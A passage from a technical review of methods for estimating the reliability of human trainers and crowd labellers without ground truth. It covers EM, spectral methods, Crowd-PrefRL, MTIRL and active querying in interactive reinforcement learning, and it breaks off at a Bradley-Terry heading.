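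Bonald and Combes compared the method with majority voting on six real datasets labelled by people. It made fewer errors on three and more on the other three. On judgements of web search results, its error rate was 3 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for majority voting. On the 800 language questions that Raykar and colleagues also used, its error rate was 38 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for majority voting. The workers there answered about 49 questions each on average, so if the questions had been assigned at random, a typical pair would have shared only about three, too few to give a useful estimate of how often they agree.

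A safer use of the formula is to set EM's starting values, which EM then improves using all the verdicts. Zhang and colleagues prove that starting from agreement and running even one round of EM estimates the trainers' error rates about as accurately as any method could, if there are enough trainers and items. The practical gain was small on five real data sets, where the error of their version differed by at most about one percentage point from that of EM started from the majority's answers. Both versions beat majority voting on all five. Starting from agreement helps protect against a bad local optimum, which an operator cannot easily detect, and in simulation EM reached the solution in fewer rounds with this start.

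### Reversal symmetry

A squared margin doesn't determine the margin's sign, so Ana's squared margin of 0.64 fits a reliability of either 0.9 or 0.1. The rates of agreement show which trainers' margins have the same sign, because two trainers agree more than half the time if their reliabilities are both above 0.5 or both below it, and less than half the time if one is above and the other below. The only remaining question is whether to reverse all the signs together.

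More verdicts cannot answer it. If half the actions are right, the probability of the verdicts $y_1, \dots, y_N$ on one item is

$$\tfrac12\prod_n P(y_n\mid\text{right})+\tfrac12\prod_n P(y_n\mid\text{wrong}).$$

Replacing every C by 1 − C swaps each trainer's probability of giving an answer when the action is right with the probability of giving the same answer when it is wrong. The two products switch, and their sum stays the same. This is true for every item and every possible set of verdicts, so the two solutions have equal likelihood however much data there is. If the proportion p of right actions is also unknown, the reversed solution replaces it with 1 − p. With full confusion matrices, it also swaps the two rows of each matrix.

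Choosing between the correct solution and the reversed one requires an assumption, and the common assumptions can lead to different choices. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, suggest assuming that most advisers beat chance. Bonald and Combes assume that the average margin is positive. With reliabilities of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45, most trainers are below chance but the average margin is positive, so the first assumption picks the reversed solution and the second picks the correct one. With 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, most trainers beat chance but the average margin is negative, so the first assumption picks the correct solution and the second picks the reversed one. A third option, mentioned in the 2024 review by Ibrahim and colleagues, is to know that one particular trainer beats chance. This is the easiest assumption for an operator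 to check, because it concerns only one person.

The sign can be hard to recover even when the assumption is true. Bonald and Combes simulated 50 workers and 10,000 questions, with each worker answering a quarter of the questions. Two workers were right 95 per cent of the time, two were wrong 95 per cent of the time, and the other 46 were right about 51 per cent of the time. The first four cancel out, so the sign depends on the slight lean of the other 46. Triangular Estimation got 19 per cent of the questions wrong, close to the 18 per cent achievable with the true reliabilities. Ten rounds of EM from the starting values of Zhang and colleagues got 40 per cent wrong.

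The symmetry is weaker when questions have more than two answers and each trainer has a single reliability. Reversing a margin of C − 1/k would require a reliability of 2/k − C. With four actions, this is 0.5 − C, which is negative for any trainer who is right more than half the time, so one such trainer is enough to rule out the reversal.

### Conditions for recovering full confusion matrices

Giving each trainer a single reliability is a special case. If trainers can be lenient or strict, the model needs two numbers per trainer and the proportion p, which makes seven unknowns for three trainers. From their verdicts, we can calculate three approval rates, three rates of agreement between pairs, and the rate at which all three approve. These seven quantities are just enough to estimate the unknowns, but calculating the last one requires items that all three trainers judged.

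Counting equations is only a rough guide to whether the unknowns can be determined. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, discuss a known example with three latent categories and four yes-or-no answers. It has 14 unknowns and 15 independent frequencies, but changing the unknowns can vary the frequencies in only 13 independent ways, so infinitely many solutions fit equally well.

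Joseph Kruskal's theorem about three-way tables provides a more reliable test. It requires three *views* of each item that are conditionally independent given the truth. A view can be one trainer's answer or the combined answers of a group. Each view has a *Kruskal rank*, the largest number j such that every set of j rows in its table is linearly independent. With K possible truths, the model is identifiable if the three ranks add up to at least 2K + 2. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the total must be six and no rank can exceed two, so the answers in every view must depend on the truth. A trainer who says "right" 90 per cent of the time regardless of the truth has a rank of one and cannot serve as a view. With four possible actions, the total must be at least ten out of a maximum of twelve, so the model can still be identifiable if one view confuses some of the actions.

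The theorem determines the tables but not which action each row represents. With four actions, there are 24 ways to match the latent categories to actions, and reversal is the two-action case of this problem. Zhang and colleagues divide the workers into three groups and assume that, on average within each group, the correct answer is more likely than any particular wrong one. Individual workers can violate this assumption as long as their group's average satisfies it. The three groups' average tables must also be nonsingular, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others.

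Allman and colleagues note that conditions like these usually fail only for exceptional values, such as a trainer whose reliability is exactly 0.5. If the parameters were drawn at random from a continuous range, they would have zero probability of taking such a value. Allman and colleagues call this *generic identifiability* and consider it sufficient for most data analysis. It is less useful when a learner has only a few hundred verdicts, because a trainer with a reliability of 0.52 meets the theorem's conditions but still makes the estimates unstable.

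Few items may have verdicts from three trainers, so it is useful to know when pairs suffice. They generally don't for right-or-wrong verdicts with full tables, because each additional trainer brings two unknowns and the pairwise data add only two independent facts, which leaves the proportion p undetermined. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) shows that pairs can suffice if some trainers are near-experts. For each possible truth, there must be a trainer who almost never gives that answer when it is false. One example is a trainer who says "right" only about right actions, even if they miss many of them. On the items this trainer approves, the truth is almost certainly "right", so the other trainers' answers there show their sensitivity directly. The same trainer or another near-expert must do the same for "wrong".

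The operator doesn't need to know who the near-experts are. Ibrahim and colleagues (2019) recommend distributing items so that every pair of trainers shares some, which guarantees that everyone overlaps with the expert. Ibrahim and colleagues also estimate that pairs need less data than groups of three, because the number of shared items required for a reliable table grows with the number of possible answers for a three-way table but not for a two-way table.

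### The Spectral Meta-Learner

With many trainers there are many triangles, and each gives a slightly different estimate. The *Spectral Meta-Learner* of Parisi and colleagues combines all the pairwise data. It uses the *covariance* between two trainers' answers, which is the average product of their answers after subtracting each trainer's own average. The subtraction removes each trainer's general tendency to approve or disapprove.

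If errors are conditionally independent, two trainers' answers vary together only because both respond to the truth. Let ψ be a trainer's sensitivity and η the specificity. The trainer's average answer is 2ψ − 1 when the action is right and 1 − 2η when it is wrong, a difference of 2(ψ + η − 1). The covariance is p(1 − p) times the product of the two trainers' differences. Writing π = (ψ + η)/2 for *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, this becomes

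$$\operatorname{cov}_{ij} = 4p(1-p)\,(2\pi_i-1)(2\pi_j-1).$$

Each entry is therefore one number for trainer i times one number for trainer j, apart from a common factor. A matrix built in this way has *rank one*, which means that every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. The list is the matrix's leading *eigenvector*, a list that the matrix merely rescales when it multiplies it. In the example with Ana, Ben and Cleo, the matrix is

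$$\begin{pmatrix}0.64&0.32&0.16\\0.32&0.16&0.08\\0.16&0.08&0.04\end{pmatrix},$$

and its leading eigenvector is proportional to (0.8, 0.4, 0.2), the three margins. These numbers become the weights in a weighted vote. The person who approves 90 per cent of actions regardless has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and gets a weight of zero.

The data provide the off-diagonal entries the method needs, but the diagonal entries they provide are just the variances of each trainer's answers, which are 1 for all three trainers here. Parisi and colleagues discard these values and work out the diagonal that best fits the other entries. Leaving the diagonal at 1 makes the leading eigenvector proportional to (1, 0.93, 0.60) instead of (1, 0.50, 0.25). The ranking is still correct, but Ben and Cleo can together outvote Ana, so the result is the same as a majority vote and accuracy drops from 90 to 83.4 per cent.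 This error shrinks as the number of trainers grows, because the diagonal makes up a smaller share of the matrix.

Even with the right diagonal, the weights are only approximately optimal. The optimal log-odds weight is close to 2m near chance but grows much faster for very good trainers. Five trainers with accuracy 0.6 can therefore outvote one with accuracy 0.9 under the Spectral Meta-Learner, while the optimal rule would require six. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can do poorly when one adviser is far better than the rest. The method also gives a lenient trainer's "right" and "wrong" the same weight, although "wrong" is stronger evidence.

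They tested it on 100 simulated classifiers with balanced accuracies between 0.3 and 0.8, each answering 600 questions. The most accurate classifier received the largest weight at least 80 per cent of the time and ranked in the top five more than 99 per cent of the time. They also applied it to 33 machine learning programs on 17 real data sets. Across all of them, EM's median accuracy was at least as high when it started from the Spectral Meta-Learner's answers as when it started from a majority vote.

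### Crowd-PrefRL

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) brought the Spectral Meta-Learner into reinforcement learning. Each trainer compares two stretches of behaviour and answers +1 for the first or −1 for the second. The correct answer is the stretch that earns more under a hidden reward function. A weighted vote combines the crowd's answers into one label per comparison, and a neural network fits a reward function to the labels. The agent trains on that reward, and the cycle repeats with new behaviour from the improved agent.

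All the feedback came from simulated users, who differed in how closely they followed the hidden reward, how much they favoured the end of a clip over its beginning, and how often they gave the wrong answer by mistake. Most had error rates between 15 and 40 per cent, roughly matching the 12 to 37 per cent an earlier study found in people. Chhan and colleagues drew 100 random crowds at each of three sizes, 7, 11 and 15 users, and had them judge the behaviour of a simulated two-legged walker. The weighted labels had fewer errors than majority voting in about 90 per cent of crowds. Most of the differences were between 0 and 4 percentage points, and they were larger when the users' error rates varied more. In nearly all crowds, the weighted labels were also more accurate than the best individual user.

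The improvement might have been greater if the diagonal of the covariance matrix had been corrected. Chhan and colleagues describe taking the leading eigenvector of the uncorrected matrix, and Parisi and colleagues' guarantee for this shortcut is weak in small crowds. For example, it gives no useful bound for a crowd of seven whose error rates are spread evenly between 15 and 40 per cent.

Chhan and colleagues tested whether fewer label errors lead the agent to learn better behaviour. They picked two crowds of 15 trainers. In the first, the weighted labels had about 4 points less error than majority voting, and in the second, the two methods had similar error. They trained agents for 4 million steps on three simulated tasks: a walking biped, a walking quadruped and a running cheetah. With the first crowd, agents trained on the weighted labels earned higher returns than those trained on majority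 labels in all three tasks, and came close to agents trained on error-free labels in the two walking tasks. With the second crowd, the gap in returns between weighted and majority labels was generally smaller.

These returns are averages over six of ten runs, because Chhan and colleagues left out the best two and the worst two. This is a reasonable way to reduce the influence of outliers, but it makes the results look steadier than they were. The first crowd came from the favourable end of the range, so a typical crowd would probably show a smaller benefit. Chhan and colleagues suggest that small gains in accuracy compound, because better labels produce a better reward function, which leads to better behaviour to compare. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

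Their last experiment concerned users who disagree about the goal. A simulated one-legged hopper could earn reward for moving forward or for jumping high. Eleven of 15 users judged it by forward speed and four by height. The agent trained on the average of the two rewards, and the users compared clips of its behaviour at two points in training. After 25,000 steps, a threshold near zero separated the weights of the four users who judged by height from those of the other eleven. After 100,000 steps, the two groups were no longer distinguishable.

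The users' goals were the same in both tests. Early on, clips with more forward movement tended to have slightly less height, so the two groups often preferred different clips. Later, the agent had learned to do both, and the clip that was better by one standard was usually better by the other. A trainer's weight therefore depends on the behaviours the agent produces as well as on the trainer. The early weights also did not measure skill, since the four users with low weights were judging height competently. In a larger version with 150 users split 110 to 40, an automatic clustering method found two groups at 25,000 steps and one at 100,000. Applying the Spectral Meta-Learner separately to each of the early groups gave labels with about 1 per cent error for the minority's goal and none for the majority's.

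Crowd-PrefRL requires every trainer to answer every query, which would be expensive with real people. The agreement identity doesn't require this, because the covariance between two trainers can be computed from just the queries they both answered. But with incomplete answers, some covariances would be based on far fewer queries than others. Chhan and colleagues leave sparse feedback and tests with human trainers to future work.

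## Updating the estimates while the agent is learning

EM and the Spectral Meta-Learner both start from a complete set of answers, but an agent that learns as it goes can't wait for one. It needs a rough estimate of each trainer's reliability after the first few answers, because those answers affect its next action, and its own estimate of which actions are best will change many times before training ends. It therefore has to grade each answer soon after receiving it, using a substitute for the unknown truth.

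Published methods differ mainly in what they use to grade each trainer. In *MTIRL*, Guo, Norman and Gerding (2022) grade each trainer against the trainers' combined verdict. Yamagata and colleagues use the agent's current policy, and Erskine and colleagues use both the policy and the other trainers. This choice determines how many trainers a method needs and whether it can work when the environment gives little reward.

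### Grading trainers against their combined verdict

MTIRL (Multi-Trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning) is for tasks in which the environment rarely gives a reward. After the agent acts, some of the trainers say whether the action was the best one available. The system combines their answers into one verdict, which becomes the agent's reward. *Multi-Advisor Sequential Decision-Making Without Ground Truth* (Guo, 2023) describes a later version that sets this reward to 0 for "right" and −1 for "wrong", because an agent that earns a positive reward for every good move may go round in circles to collect more.

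For each trainer, the system keeps two running totals: α, the evidence that the trainer's answers were right, and β, the evidence that they were wrong. Both start at zero and can take fractional values. Following a framework called *subjective logic*, Guo and colleagues turn the totals into a belief b, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u:

$$b=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+2},\qquad d=\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{\alpha+\beta+2}.$$

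The three numbers add up to 1. A new trainer has an uncertainty of 1, which falls to 0.1 once the evidence totals 18. The estimated reliability is the belief plus half the uncertainty:

$$C=b+\frac{u}{2}=\frac{\alpha+1}{\alpha+\beta+2}.$$

This is the same estimate that a flat beta prior would give. The uncertainty has a separate use, in combining the answers.

The system calculates the probability that the action is right in two ways. It applies Bayes' rule with the estimated reliabilities, and it also takes a weighted vote. In the vote, it adds up the reliabilities of the trainers who said "right" and divides by the total for everyone who answered. If ū is the average uncertainty of the trainers who answered, the blend is

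$$P(\text{right})=(1-\bar u)\,P_{\text{Bayes}}+\bar u\,P_{\text{vote}}.$$

The vote has more influence at first, and Bayes' rule has more as evidence accumulates. Bayes' rule works better when the reliabilities are accurate, but it magnifies errors in them. It weights trainers by log-odds, so a trainer with an estimated reliability of 0.95 gets 3.5 times the weight of one at 0.7, compared with only 1.4 times in the vote. Guo tested both methods with reliabilities ranging from random numbers to the true values. The vote was generally more accurate when the numbers were mostly random, and Bayes' rule was more accurate when they were close to the true values.

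Equation 10 in the 2022 paper, which gives the vote for "wrong", has a misprint that repeats the numerator from the formula for "right". With this misprint, both answers would always get the same share of the vote, and the estimates for a group of new trainers would never change. The numerator should add up the reliabilities of the trainers who said "wrong", as it does in Guo's thesis.

The gap between the two probabilities, i = |P(right) − P(wrong)|, measures confidence in the verdict. The system adds i to α for every trainer who agreed with the verdict and to β for every trainer who disagreed, so a close decision changes the estimates less than a clear one.

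Suppose five new trainers split 3 to 2 in favour of an action. All have an estimated reliability of 0.5, so Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.5. The vote gives 3/5 = 0.6, and because ū is 1, the blend is also 0.6. The confidence is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Each trainer in the majority now has α = 0.2 and a reliability of 1.2/2.2, or about 0.545. The other two have β = 0.2 and a reliability of 1/2.2, or about 0.455. If the same trainers split the same way over the next action, the confidence rises to 0.30 and the estimates move to 0.60 and 0.40.

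Bayes' rule alone could not have made the first step, for the same reason that EM gets stuck when every trainer starts at 0.5. Guo's thesis nevertheless reports a test in which Bayes' rule with this update got about 75 per cent of questions right, so the program must have broken the tie in a way that the formulas don't show. The vote breaks the tie by favouring the majority. This also settles the choice between a solution and its reversal, but only if more than half of the trainers are better than chance, as Guo and colleagues assume explicitly.

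Although its steps are small, the update can overestimate a trainer's reliability. Suppose a trainer always agrees with the verdict, and each verdict has a probability of 0.8 of being correct. EM would count each of the trainer's answers as 0.8 right and 0.2 wrong, so its estimate would approach 0.8. MTIRL adds 0.6 to α and nothing to β each time, so its estimate approaches 1. The trainer's own answer also influences the verdict, which raises the estimate further.

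### Tests of the trust model

In their first experiment, Guo and colleagues gave 50 simulated trainers 1,000 questions with two possible answers. Each trainer answered a given question with probability 0.1, so a question had five answers on average. They varied the mean of the trainers' reliability from 0.51 to 1 and the standard deviation from 0 to 0.5, and ran each of the 300 combinations 100 times. The blend was more accurate than Bayes' rule alone, the weighted vote and a simple majority in almost all conditions. The difference between the blend and the other method was significant in 487 of 900 statistical tests. In many of the other tests, the average trainer was nearly perfect, so every method did well and there was little difference to detect.

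Guo later ran a similar experiment with 1,000 repetitions and found significant differences in 1,084 of 1,500 tests. The table shows the percentage of questions each method got right, averaged over all values of the trainers' mean reliability. All three methods use the confidence-sized update.

| Standard deviation of reliability | Blend | Bayes' rule | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.7 | 75.4 | 82.9 |
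| 0.1 | 83.5 | 77.0 | 83.6 |
| 0.2 | 87.3 | 80.4 | 84.1 |
| 0.3 | 89.6 | 82.6 | 83.9 |
| 0.5 | 89.7 | 81.9 | 82.6 |

When all trainers are equally good, there are no differences between them to learn, and the vote does slightly better than the blend. The blend's advantage grows as the trainers become more varied, because a wide spread includes trainers below 0.5. In the vote, a trainer at 0.2 still adds a little weight to whichever answer they choose, while Bayes' rule treats their choice as evidence against that answer.

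Most of the improvement over Bayes' rule comes from the blend, which adds between six and eight percentage points. The confidence-sized update adds only about one point over a standard trust model based on the beta distribution. These experiments did not include EM refitted to all the answers so far, so they don't show how much accuracy the online method gives up for its speed. Guo (2023), in *Multi-Advisor Dynamic Decision Making*, lists heavy computation and poor estimates from small data sets among the drawbacks of existing methods such as EM, but a comparison with EM would still be useful.

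### Asking again about doubtful verdicts

A learning agent returns to the same states many times, so MTIRL stores the trainers' answers for each state-action pair and reuses them. This saves the trainers work but risks repeating an early mistake. When the agent returns to a pair, MTIRL therefore recalculates the verdict from the stored answers and the latest reliability estimates, then asks the trainers again with probability 1 − i, where i is the confidence in the verdict. After the 3 to 2 split among new trainers, the chance of asking again would be 80 per cent. If better reliability estimates later raised i to 0.9 for the same five answers, the chance would fall to 10 per cent.

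If the system asks about the same pair again, it pools the new answers with the old ones. The version in Guo's thesis first removes the evidence the pair contributed last time, so that the pair does not count twice towards a trainer's reliability. Pooling works well in simulation because the simulated trainers can give a different answer each time. A person who repeats a mistaken opinion would increase the system's confidence in its verdict without making the verdict more accurate. Cederborg and colleagues pointed out the same weakness in Advise.

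Guo and colleagues tested the rule on a ten-by-ten grid, where the agent had to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. Five simulated trainers judged every action the agent asked about, and their judgments replaced the environment's reward. One version of the agent asked about each state-action pair once, another asked after every action, and the full system used the re-asking rule. When the trainers' average reliability was between 0.55 and 0.9, the full system came closest to the best policy. Outside that range, the three versions performed about equally well. Of 100 statistical tests, 38 showed a significant difference.

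The agent that asked after every action used about ten times as much feedback as the other two. It still did worse than the full system because each new verdict overwrote the previous one, so a wrong verdict could replace a correct one and accuracy never improved. The agent that asked only once often got stuck in loops because it could not correct wrong verdicts. When the average reliability was below 0.8, it needed almost twice as many training steps as the full system.

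All three versions estimated reliability the same way, so this experiment tests the re-asking rule and provides little evidence about the trust model. Guo and colleagues also report that at an average reliability of 0.7, agents with five trainers learned about 90 per cent of the best policy, while agents with one trainer learned about 70 per cent. That comparison combines the effects of weighting the trainers and of having five times as many answers to each question.

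### Grading trainers against the agent's policy

Yamagata and colleagues keep the environment's reward and use what the agent has learned from it to grade the trainers. For one trainer and one state-action pair, let $h^+$ be the number of "right" answers, $h^-$ the number of "wrong" answers, and μ the current probability that the action is best. Each round of EM sets

$$C_{s,a}=\frac{\mu\,h^+ +(1-\mu)\,h^-}{h^+ + h^-}.$$

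The next round recalculates μ from the agent's policy, that trainer's answers and the new value of C. Other trainers' answers influence the estimate only indirectly, by changing the agent's behaviour and therefore the experience it gathers. The method can therefore assess a trainer who works alone, but it does not use agreement between trainers as evidence.

The agent's policy provides some information even before the agent has learned anything. With four actions and no preference among them, each action has a probability of 0.75 of being wrong, so EM gives a higher reliability estimate to a trainer who says "wrong" more often. If the agent moves at random, a trainer with a reliability of 0.8 says "wrong" 65 per cent of the time, and a trainer with a reliability of 0.2 does so 35 per cent of the time. With one verdict per pair and enough rounds of EM, their estimated reliabilities average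 0.65 and 0.35. Both are on the correct side of 0.5, although a trainer who says "wrong" to everything would be rated perfectly reliable. As the agent learns, its preferences become a better guide to which actions are right, except where it has come to prefer a bad action.

The method then combines the estimates for individual pairs into one running estimate for each trainer. Whenever the agent visits a pair, the running estimate moves part of the way towards the pair's estimate:

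$$C \leftarrow C+\eta\,(C_{s,a}-C),\qquad \eta=\frac{\lambda_{s,a}}{\lambda_{s,a}+\lambda}.$$

Here λ is the *precision* of the running estimate, which is one divided by its expected squared error, and $\lambda_{s,a}$ is the precision of the pair's estimate. When the errors of the two estimates are independent, this learning rate η gives their most accurate weighted average. If the running estimate is 0.6 with precision 9 and the pair's estimate is 1.0 with precision 1, η is 0.1 and the running estimate moves to 0.64.

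The true precision of a pair's estimate is unknown, so Yamagata and colleagues use a rough substitute: the number of verdicts from that trainer in the state, multiplied by the sum of the absolute Q-values there. The Q-values start at zero and usually grow as the agent learns, so later estimates count for more than those from the first few games. Yamagata and colleagues note that the substitute works only if the Q-values start at or near zero. But a large Q-value means only that the agent expects a large reward or penalty, and that expectation may be wrong. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because an agent that visits a pair repeatedly will average in the same few verdicts each time.

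The main test used the small Pac-Man game and eight simulated trainers with reliabilities spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9. Each trainer commented on 20 per cent of the agent's moves. Averaged over 200 runs of 2,000 games, the estimates for all eight trainers converged towards the true values. The agent that estimated reliability earned more reward than both an agent that fixed every trainer's reliability, C, at 0.8 and an agent with no trainers.

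The comparison with the agent that used a fixed reliability value isolates the effect of estimating reliability, because both agents had the same kind of feedback and the same learning algorithm. However, this set of trainers put the fixed value at a disadvantage. With equal weights, the trainers at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 cancel out those at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on average, leaving one trainer who guesses and one at 0.9. Correct weights would make the three trainers who are usually wrong useful. Estimating reliability would help much less if all the trainers were between 0.7 and 0.9. The comparison with the agent that had no trainers combines the benefit of estimating reliability with the benefit of receiving any feedback.

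### Using the policy and the other trainers together

Erskine and colleagues fit a single model to all the feedback by variational inference. They use the agent's policy as the initial probability that each action is best. Then, much like EM, the method alternates between updating the distribution over each trainer's reliability and recalculating those probabilities from the policy and every trainer's feedback.

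The agent uses the final probabilities directly as its policy. If left has a 0.7 probability of being the best action, the agent goes left 70 per cent of the time. The agent therefore keeps exploring where it is unsure and acts more consistently as evidence builds up.

Because the probabilities depend on every trainer's answers, a trainer's estimated reliability can rise through agreement with reliable trainers, even when the agent has not yet learned whether the action is good. The model also rescores old answers at every update. If a trainer approves of an action that the agent wrongly rates as bad, the trainer's estimated reliability falls at first, but if the agent later learns that the action is good, the next update counts the same answer as evidence that the trainer is reliable. MTIRL would keep its original evidence in the totals unless it queried that state-action pair again.

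The model gives much more weight to a new trainer's answers than MTIRL does. With the Beta(90, 10) prior, the first "right" from any trainer multiplies the odds that an action is best by about 9.4, even if that trainer is wrong most of the time. In MTIRL, a new trainer's answer doesn't change the result of Bayes' rule and counts only in the vote.

### Choosing which actions to ask about

Erskine and colleagues also let the agent choose which actions to ask the trainers about. After each game, the agent calculates how uncertain it is about every action it took, and asks about the most uncertain ones. It bases this calculation on both the trainers' earlier verdicts and its own experience. To represent its experience, the agent gives each Q-value a normal distribution centred on the current estimate, with a standard deviation that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. It then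 calculates the probability that each action has the highest value.

The usual measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is *entropy*, which is highest when the probability is 0.5. That is the wrong peak for a choice among several actions. With four actions and no information, each has a probability of 0.25 of being best, so an action at 0.5 is already a favourite. Erskine and colleagues therefore rescale the probability p before calculating the entropy. With N actions,

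$$p'=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/(N-1)}.$$

With four actions, a p of 0.25 becomes 0.5, which gives the maximum entropy of 1, and a p of 0.5 becomes 0.75, which gives an entropy of 0.81. Ordinary entropy would rank these two actions in the opposite order.

This rule selects questions that help the agent learn the task, which are not always the best questions for assessing a trainer. If the agent cannot yet estimate whether an action is right, it can't grade a single trainer's answer. Sending the question to several trainers helps because the agent can then check which of them agree.

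In the game experiments, four simulated trainers had reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Besides Pac-Man, the agents played Taxi, in which they deliver passengers, and Frozen Lake, in which they cross a grid without falling into holes. Frozen Lake had one open map with several routes and three maps with bottlenecks the agent had to pass through. Each score in the table is the area under the learning curve, so agents that learn faster score higher.

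| Game | No feedback | Random questions | Uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 546.9 | 632.0 | 660.8 |
| Taxi | 201.3 | 209.2 | 209.8 |
| Frozen Lake, open | 0.0 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| Frozen Lake, easy | 0.2 | 38.3 | 38.6 |
| Frozen Lake, medium | 0.0 | 31.4 | 35.1 |
| Frozen Lake, hard | 0.0 | 19.1 | 26.4 |

Choosing uncertain actions made little difference in Taxi and on the easy map, but it raised the score by 38 per cent on the hardest map. Erskine and colleagues suggest the method works best when success depends on a few critical moves. If several actions are equally good, the agent remains uncertain about which is best and may use its questions on a choice that doesn't matter.

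They also tested the method on a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted as a substitute for preclinical trials of some insulin treatments. The agent chose insulin doses for three virtual patients to try to keep their blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. Five simulated trainers, with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, judged its doses against those of an existing insulin controller. Over all of training, the adult patient was in the target range 60.6 per cent of the time with no feedback, 80.4 per cent with random questions and 88.6 per cent with questions about uncertain actions. The figures were 45.7, 69.6 and 75.6 per cent for the adolescent, and 36.7, 49.5 and 54.4 per cent for the child.

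None of these results isolates the effect of reliability estimation, because both agents that received feedback also estimated reliability. The improvement from no feedback to random questions shows the combined effect of having trainers and estimating their reliability. In the diabetes test, this was between 70 and 80 per cent of the total improvement. The further improvement from random questions to questions about uncertain actions shows the effect of choosing questions, provided the two agents received equal amounts of feedback.

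The direct evidence for estimating a trainer's reliability, C, comes from the separate Pac-Man test, which compared estimating C with fixing it at 0.8. Estimation helped except when the true value was 0.8. The fixed value's advantage in that case may be partly due to the prior, which would have started the estimating agent at 0.9. An operator with good records of a trainer's past accuracy should use them to set either a fixed C or the centre of the prior.

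### Forgetting old evidence

An old estimate of a trainer's reliability can be misleading because the trainer has changed, for example through tiredness or practice, or because the agent graded the trainer badly when it knew less. Grading all the old verdicts again, as Erskine and colleagues do, corrects the agent's early mistakes but doesn't help when a trainer has changed, because their model still uses one reliability per trainer for the whole of training.

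Yamagata and colleagues deal with both problems by gradually forgetting old evidence. At each update, they multiply the precision of the running estimate by 0.98 before adding the precision of the new evidence. Without this decay, the precision would keep growing and the learning rate would shrink towards zero. If the evidence is equally precise at each step, the decay makes the learning rate level off at about 0.02, and an old observation loses half its influence after 34 updates.

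Forgetting makes the estimate less steady. If each update were an independent right-or-wrong grade for a trainer whose reliability is 0.8, the estimate would fluctuate with a standard error of about 0.04, however long training lasted. Repeated visits to the same pairs would probably make the fluctuations larger. The published curves are averages over 200 runs, which smooths out the fluctuations. A decay factor closer to 1 makes the estimate steadier but slower to reflect a change in the trainer's reliability.

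Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, instead model the possibility that a trainer's skill changes. Their agent receives recommended actions from a single trainer and keeps a probability for each of five skill levels, from random guessing to almost always choosing the best action. One version of the agent assumes that the trainer's level never changes, while the other assumes a 5 per cent chance at every step that the trainer has switched to a different level. Both versions know how their environment works and calculate action values in advance, so they can estimate the trainer's skill without first learning the task.

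Asmar and Kochenderfer tested two agents in a game where the agent has to catch an opponent, and changed the trainer's skill at set times. One agent allowed for such changes and the other did not. After the trainer got worse, the first agent recovered quickly, while the second followed bad advice for much longer. When the trainer's skill stayed constant and advice arrived at every step, allowing for changes barely reduced performance.

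The drawback of expecting changes was clearer when the agent had to use a turn to ask for advice and the trainer was guessing. An agent that never asked scored −10.8. The agent that assumed a constant level soon stopped asking, with 0.33 questions per game and a score of −11.3. The agent that expected changes asked 5.75 questions per game and scored −12.6. It kept asking the useless trainer because, without new evidence, its beliefs drifted back towards treating all five levels as equally likely over about 33 steps, roughly the length of a game.

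When no feedback arrives, Yamagata and colleagues' decay leaves the estimate where it was and only makes it easier to change, so a trainer with a low estimate keeps it until new answers raise it. Asmar and Kochenderfer suggest linking changes in reliability to identifiable events, such as a change of operator. An agent could then keep a long memory during a shift and become less certain of its estimate only when a new person takes over.

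### Choosing a method

If the environment gives little or no reward, the agent's policy is a poor standard for judging trainers' answers during most of training. MTIRL is the natural choice in that case, but it needs enough trainers. A lone trainer determines every verdict and so gets credit for agreeing with themselves. By MTIRL's formulas, the trainer's estimate would rise from 0.5 to 0.67 after one answer and to 0.83 after five, whatever the trainer said. Two new trainers who both answer every question would always have identical estimates, because agreement raises both equally and disagreement produces a tie with zero confidence. The system needs a third trainer to begin to tell them apart.

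If the environment gives regular rewards, replacing them with the trainers' verdicts, as MTIRL does, discards useful information. Both extensions of Advise keep the rewards and can work with one trainer. With several trainers, the model by Erskine and colleagues is the better starting point, because it also uses agreement among the trainers and can correct its early grading. Its strong prior needs weakening when feedback is scarce, and the model needs some form of forgetting if the trainers' reliability is likely to change during training. Both extensions store a separate value for every state-action pair, which restricts them to small problems.

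When feedback is limited, it matters more which questions the agent asks. Asking about uncertain actions is worth the extra computation in tasks with bottlenecks, but random questions do nearly as well in open tasks. MTIRL's re-asking rule suits an agent that often returns to the same states.

When each question carries a penalty, an agent that is unsure about a trainer may not ask at all. Asmar and Kochenderfer found this in a game where the agent collects rock samples and loses one point per question. Their adaptive agents never asked, even when the trainer was excellent, and an agent that never asks scores 10.2. An agent that assumed the trainer was good scored 11.8 with an excellent trainer and 3.2 with one who guessed. Never asking avoided a large loss but also kept the agent from discovering a good trainer.

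*MADDM* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2023) addresses the related problem of which advisers to pay. Its method weighs the advisers' fees against the value of a correct decision, again without access to the truth. Guo's thesis gives the example of a $1,000 loan at 9 per cent interest, which earns $90 if the borrower repays and loses $1,000 if the borrower defaults. Lending is worthwhile only if the borrower is more than about 92 per cent likely to repay, so the lender may need several good advisers to be sure enough, whereas one may be enough for a decision with less at stake.

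## Estimating reliability from comparisons between behaviours

Storing a separate value for every state-action pair is impractical for a walking robot that never encounters exactly the same state twice. Designers of such agents usually collect comparisons between behaviours and fit a reward function to them. Crowd-PrefRL merges the trainers' judgments of each comparison into a single label before fitting the reward function, so it needs several trainers to judge each comparison. Other methods estimate the reward function and the trainers' reliability together, and some can learn from comparisons that only one trainer has judged.

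### The Bradley-Terry model

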